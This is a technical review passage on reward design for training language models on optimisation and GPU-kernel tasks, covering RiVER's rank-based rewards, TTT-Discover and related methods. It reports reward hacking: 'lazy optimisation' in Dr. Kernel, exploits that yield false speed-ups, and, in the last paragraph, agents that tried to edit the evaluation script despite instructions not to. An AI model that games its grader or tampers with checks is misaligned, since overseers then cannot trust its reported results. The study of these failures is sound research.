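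KernelBench fixes the size of each task's input, so a model can earn a high score with a program that is fast only at that size. Baronio and colleagues note that their speed-ups are accurate only for those sizes on the NVIDIA H200 chips they used. Specialising a program for one size is a standard optimisation technique, but if a user's inputs vary in size, the new program may be slower than the one it replaced. Similarly, if the reward for a delivery route depends only on distance, the shortest route may reach a customer after closing time.

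If the missing requirement is a hard limit, such as available memory or opening hours, the trainer can add it to the feasibility check. Otherwise the trainer has to add it to the objective, which can create new problems. In *Dr. Kernel*, the model learned "lazy optimisation", rewriting a minor operation and leaving the slow parts to PyTorch. In one program, the model's own kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the running time. To discourage lazy optimisation, *Dr. Kernel* added the share of GPU time spent in the model's kernels to the reward.

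A slower program can score higher under their formula, though they argue that the speed-up term dominates because the share of runtime spent in a program's own kernels can't exceed 1. Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds. One program also takes 10 milliseconds, 1 of them in its own kernel, and scores 1 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.1. Another takes 12 milliseconds, 8 of them in its own kernels, and scores 1 + 0.83 + 0.67 = 2.5. In their experiments, adding this term along with a filter for lazy answers raised the proportion of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, so the flaw was probably not a serious problem there.

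## Rewards that compare a model's answers with one another

Many optimisation problems have no good reference solver. The programming site AtCoder holds heuristic contests in which hundreds of people write programs for a newly invented optimisation problem, and the best possible score may never be known. Lin and colleagues trained language models on these contests with a method called RiVER, which ranks each model's programs against one another.

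### Ranking programs on the same inputs

The model reads the contest's problem statement and writes 16 programs. All of them run on the same 10 hidden instances, and the contest's own evaluator checks and scores their output. RiVER then ranks the programs on each instance separately, with r = 1 for the best. In a group of G programs, a program's reward on one instance is

- −1 if it crashes, runs out of time or breaks a constraint
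- 1 if it is alone in first place
- (G − 1 − r) / (G − 3) − 0.5 otherwise, where RiVER clips the fraction to between 0 and 1

For 16 programs the fraction is (15 − r)/13, so second place earns 0.5, third place 0.42, and the last two places −0.5. Programs with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. Two programs that tie for first both have rank 1.5, which gives a fraction just above 1. After clipping, each gets 0.5. Suppose the contest asks for short tours and the group produces these results on one instance:

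| Number of programs | Tour length | Rank | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 510 | 3 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 600 | 8.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 700 | 14 | −0.42 |
| 2 | none (failed) | none | −1.00 |

If one of the two leaders had found a tour of 499, it would have received a reward of 1, and the other would still have received 0.5 as the runner-up. The reward for the best tour therefore depends on how many programs find it. If eight programs found it, each would get 0.31, and if all 16 did, each would get 0.

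RiVER averages a program's rewards over the 10 instances and uses that average directly as the advantage, without subtracting the group's mean. If all 16 programs in a group fail, each gets an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely, whereas under standard GRPO their advantages would all be zero.

### Two faults of averaged scores

A simpler method would be to average each program's raw scores over the instances and give the averages to GRPO. Lin and colleagues identify two problems with this. The first, which they call *scale dominance*, is that instances with large numbers decide the average. In this example, higher scores are better:

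| Instance | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 55 | 20 |
| Average | 3,305 | 3,350 |

Program A is at least twice as good as program B on two of the three instances, and B is 2% better on the third, but B has the higher average. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't correct this because it comes after the averaging. Ranking the programs on each instance does, since A ranks first on two of them. A quality ratio would also solve the problem.

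The other fault, *frequency dominance*, is that solutions the model writes often can outweigh a better one it writes rarely. Suppose that one program scores 100, ten variants of a routine method score 80, and five programs fail and score 0. GRPO gives the best program an advantage of 1.14 and each routine one 0.62. The routine programs' advantages add up to 6.2, more than five times that of the best program, so the update may mostly teach the model to keep using the routine method. On a single instance, RiVER would give the best program 1 and each routine program 0.15, or 1.5 in total, so the routine method would still have the larger share, but by a much smaller margin.

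The fault occurs only when worse answers in the group pull the average down. If the other 15 programs had all scored 80, GRPO would have given each of them a negative advantage.

### Training on twelve contests

Lin and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, on 12 contests and compared RiVER with five other ways of turning the same scores into rewards. The ratings below come from ALE-Bench, which consists of earlier AtCoder contests and rates models on the site's scale for human contestants. The pass/fail columns, which are not in the paper, average scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench and on USACO, a set of olympiad programming problems. These benchmarks accept only correct programs.

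| Reward | Qwen3 rating | Qwen3 pass/fail | GLM rating | GLM pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 845 | 48.6 | 805 | 42.8 |
| Averaged raw score | 903 | 48.7 | 886 | 44.7 |
| Raw score with risk-sensitive weights | 904 | 48.8 | 916 | 44.2 |
| 1 for the highest raw score, 0 for the rest | 926 | 48.4 | 915 | 45.0 |
| Score standardised on each instance | 935 | 48.2 | 929 | 44.7 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 48.5 | 931 | 43.9 |
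| RiVER | 987 | 51.0 | 962 | 46.2 |

RiVER has the best result in every column, although about three-quarters of human participants have ratings above 987. For Qwen3-8B, evenly spaced ranks account for 115 of the 142 points gained, and the extra reward for the winner adds the other 27. Most of the improvement in contests therefore seems to come from ranking on each instance.

On the pass/fail benchmarks, the extra reward for the winner seems to matter more. The five alternatives left Qwen3-8B within half a point of where it started. RiVER raised its scores from 56.1 to 58.3 on LiveCodeBench v5, from 49.2 to 51.4 on v6, and from 40.4 to 43.3 on USACO. The model trained on only 12 problems, none of which had a known correct answer.

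The paper's results support the claim that RiVER transferred best to pass/fail problems for both models. The results for the second model, GLM-Z1-9B, don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that training on raw scores improves contest ratings but fails to transfer. Training this model on averaged raw scores raised its LiveCodeBench v5 score from 49.2 to 53.3, compared with 54.7 for RiVER. Over all three benchmarks, it gained 1.9 points with raw scores and 3.5 with RiVER. The scores are averages of three runs, but the paper gives no error margins and doesn't make clear whether the runs repeated the training or only the tests.

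None of the five alternatives used a ratio to a reference solver. The closest one standardised the scores on each instance, which, like a ratio, puts them on a common scale. So the experiment shows that RiVER's rewards work better than several other uses of the same scores, but it doesn't show that they work better than the graded rewards in *Forge*. That comparison would have needed only one decent program per contest, run once on each instance.

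The programs show what the models learned. One training contest has 300 points drifting across a map whose opposite edges connect. The program has to join them into 10 groups of 30, and the penalty for each bond is the distance between its two points when the bond is made. The untrained Qwen3-8B wrote a program that put points 1 to 30 in one group, 31 to 60 in the next and so on, regardless of their positions. After training on raw scores, the model's program started each group from one point and added the points nearest to it. After training with RiVER, its program repeatedly added the point closest to any member of the group, which makes the bonds shorter. Both trained versions make every bond at the start, so neither waits for points to drift closer together.

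### Competing with earlier results

The standard can also come from the model's own past results. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, trained a neural network with tree search to pack boxes into the smallest possible bin. Programs such as AlphaZero learn board games by playing against themselves, so their opponent is always about as strong as they are. Packing has no opponent, so the team compared each result with the network's recent ones. A packing earned +1 if it beat the 75th percentile of the last 250 results and −1 if it fell short. Ties got +1 or −1 at random unless the packing was perfect, because a fixed +1 would have rewarded the network for not improving.

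Ranking had a large effect in three dimensions. On problems with 10 boxes, the network trained with ranking had an average score of 0.90 without tree search, compared with 0.81 when it trained on the unranked score, which compares the bin with an ideal cube of the same total volume. In two dimensions, a threshold at the median helped slightly, but one at the 75th percentile made the network worse. Laterre and colleagues point out that a perfect two-dimensional packing earned an unranked score of 1.0 and the next best earned 0.96, a difference that is easy to miss in training. Ranking can turn those two scores into rewards of +1 and −1.

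The weakness of this scheme is that the 250 results come from different problems, so a mediocre packing of an easy set of boxes can beat the threshold while an excellent packing of a hard one falls short. The team tried having the network solve the same problem several times, but this did not help, probably because their problems were all about equally hard. GRPO and RiVER avoid this weakness by comparing only answers to the same problem.

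Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, set the standard in the prompt. Their model improves heuristics over many rounds. Each prompt usually shows it one or more earlier heuristics, and the reward depends on whether the new one beats the best of those:

| New heuristic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Better than the best one in the prompt | 1 + Δ |
| Worse | −0.375 × Δ |
| Performs exactly like one in the prompt | −0.6 |
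| Unusable | −0.75 to −1 |

Here Δ is the relative difference in performance, capped at 1. If the best heuristic in the prompt produces tours with an average length of 6.40, a new one that averages 6.25 receives a reward of 1.02, and one that averages 6.60 receives a penalty of 0.01. Returning the old heuristic brings a penalty of 0.6, much larger than the penalty for a failed attempt at improvement.

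Huang and colleagues also come closest to comparing a moving standard with a fixed one. They replaced the reward with one proportional to performance relative to the seed, the heuristic the search began with. The figures are optimality gaps averaged over three runs. In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and the program must place each before the next arrives.

| Reward | Online bin packing | Orienteering |
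|---|---|---|
| Best heuristic in the prompt as the standard | 0.71% | 17.41% |
| Two levels: beats the prompt's best, or doesn't | 1.04% | 17.44% |
| Performance relative to the seed | 1.24% | 21.30% |
| No training, same model | 1.78% | 19.89% |

On orienteering, training with the fixed standard was worse than no training. Both alternatives also dropped the penalty for copying, which may explain much of the difference, so the result is not clear evidence against ratios to a reference. All the answers in a GRPO group share a prompt, and under the seed-relative reward a copy of a good heuristic scores almost as well as a small improvement on it. The two-level reward did nearly as well as the full one on orienteering, so the size of an improvement apparently mattered little there.

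### Training on a single open problem

If the goal is to find one outstanding solution to one problem, the model's average answer doesn't matter. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, continue to train a language model on the problem they want to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, draws 512 answers for each of 50 updates and returns the best of the 25,600 answers. A run costs about $500.

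TTT-Discover is designed to find new records, but it doesn't pay a bonus for them. The reward is the ordinary score, such as the inverse of a program's running time. The change is in the objective, which replaces the average reward with

log E[exp(βR)]

where E is the average over the model's answers. When β is close to 0, this behaves like the average reward, and as β grows, it approaches the maximum. Apart from a drift penalty, the advantage of an answer is exp(βR) divided by the group's average of exp(βR), minus 1. For four packings with quality ratios of 0.6 to 0.9 and β = 10, this gives:

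| Quality ratio | GRPO advantage | TTT-Discover advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.34 | −0.87 |
| 0.7 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 1.58 |

Only the best packing has a positive advantage. TTT-Discover adjusts β for each group so that the KL divergence between the weights and equal weighting is always the same. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, β would be ten times larger and the advantages would be the same. Dividing the scores by a reference value would therefore leave the advantages unchanged, as it does in a GRPO group whose answers are all feasible.

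The method also reuses earlier solutions as starting points, favouring those that have led to good results and those it has rarely tried. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both components on TriMul, a GPU programming contest based on a calculation in the protein-folding program AlphaFold. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Objective | Reuses earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
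|---|---|---|
| Maximum-seeking, adjusted β | Yes | 1,203 |
| Maximum-seeking, fixed β | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Maximum-seeking, adjusted β | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

Training on the average reward barely improved on plain search. Training for the maximum reward made the best program 42% faster, but only when the model could build on earlier solutions.

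TTT-Discover would have won two past AtCoder contests, though in one it started from a program that would already have come fifth. It also lowered the best known upper bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a 1955 question about splitting a run of whole numbers into two halves, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Sampling 25,600 answers from the untrained model reached 0.380906, so training accounts for only part of the gain. The method didn't beat the best existing results on another mathematical inequality or in a second GPU contest.

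Later work has made the approach cheaper. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train only a small model that suggests changes, while a larger, fixed model writes the programs. Their method scored 850.1 million points on one of the two AtCoder contests, compared with 848.4 million for TTT-Discover. On a packing task where both methods used the same large model to write the programs, theirs cost about $120 instead of $283 and scored slightly lower, 83.2 against 83.7.

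*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), on the other hand, applied ordinary GRPO at test time to programming tasks with fine-grained rewards and found that results peaked after one or two updates, then got worse with more training. It used only 320 answers and none of TTT-Discover's special components, so the two findings can both be right. Its objection that TTT-Discover wasn't compared with plain sampling at equal compute is only partly fair, because the last row of the table above uses the same number of samples, although training adds some computation.

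### Paying only for records

A model would soon learn very little from a reward given only for new records. Suppose it has already given 100 answers and isn't improving. The chance that any of its next eight answers beats the best so far is 8/108, or about 7%. In the other 93% of groups, all eight answers would get the same reward. If the reward instead goes to answers that score above the 70th percentile of past scores, about 30% of answers succeed, and 94% of groups contain both successes and failures.

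Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, train a model with 4 billion parameters to choose which machine learning experiment to try next, while another model writes the code. An experiment earns 1 if its score reaches the 70th percentile of all scores so far on the task, 0 if it falls short of that but at least matches the starting program, −0.2 if it does worse than the starting program, and −0.5 if it produces no score. On a scale where 0 is the starting program's result and 1 is the best human result, this reward led to an average of 1.03 across three tasks, compared with 0.29 for a reward given only for new records.

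The true difference is probably smaller. The raw scores behind the 1.03 are almost identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for a version of the system that uses OpenAI's o3 without any training. The trained small model's own results on the same three tasks average 0.76, which is still far better than 0.29.

### What a reference would have added

Ranking saves the work of writing a solver, running it on every problem and checking its results. Like an uncapped quality ratio, it also has no ceiling. Its main drawback is that the training reward no longer measures progress. If 16 programs all work and none tie, RiVER's rewards on an instance always add up to 0.5, whether the tours are nearly optimal or three times too long. Apart from the effect of ties, the average reward can rise only if fewer programs fail. Lin and colleagues therefore track the best score on a fixed set of separate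 instances. This shows whether the model is improving, but measuring how much room is left would require a strong reference or a bound.

RiVER also gives the full reward of 1 to the best answer in a weak group. If 15 of 16 programs fail and the other visits the cities in the order listed, that program earns 1. A reference value would barely help here, because standard GRPO gives a lone feasible answer the same advantage whatever its quality. But ranking does discard the margins between answers. If the best van route in a group is 30 blocks long, the runner-up earns 0.5 whether its route is 32 blocks long or 76.

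Moving standards are also sensitive to false results. A program with a false speed-up ranks first in its group, although ranking at least limits its reward to 1. If only records earned a reward, the false speed-up would become a record that no valid program could beat, and a method that reuses its best solutions would build on the exploit. One false score hardly changes a standard set at the 70th percentile. Juneja and colleagues still restore the evaluation script before every test, because their agents sometimes tried to edit it despite instructions not to.
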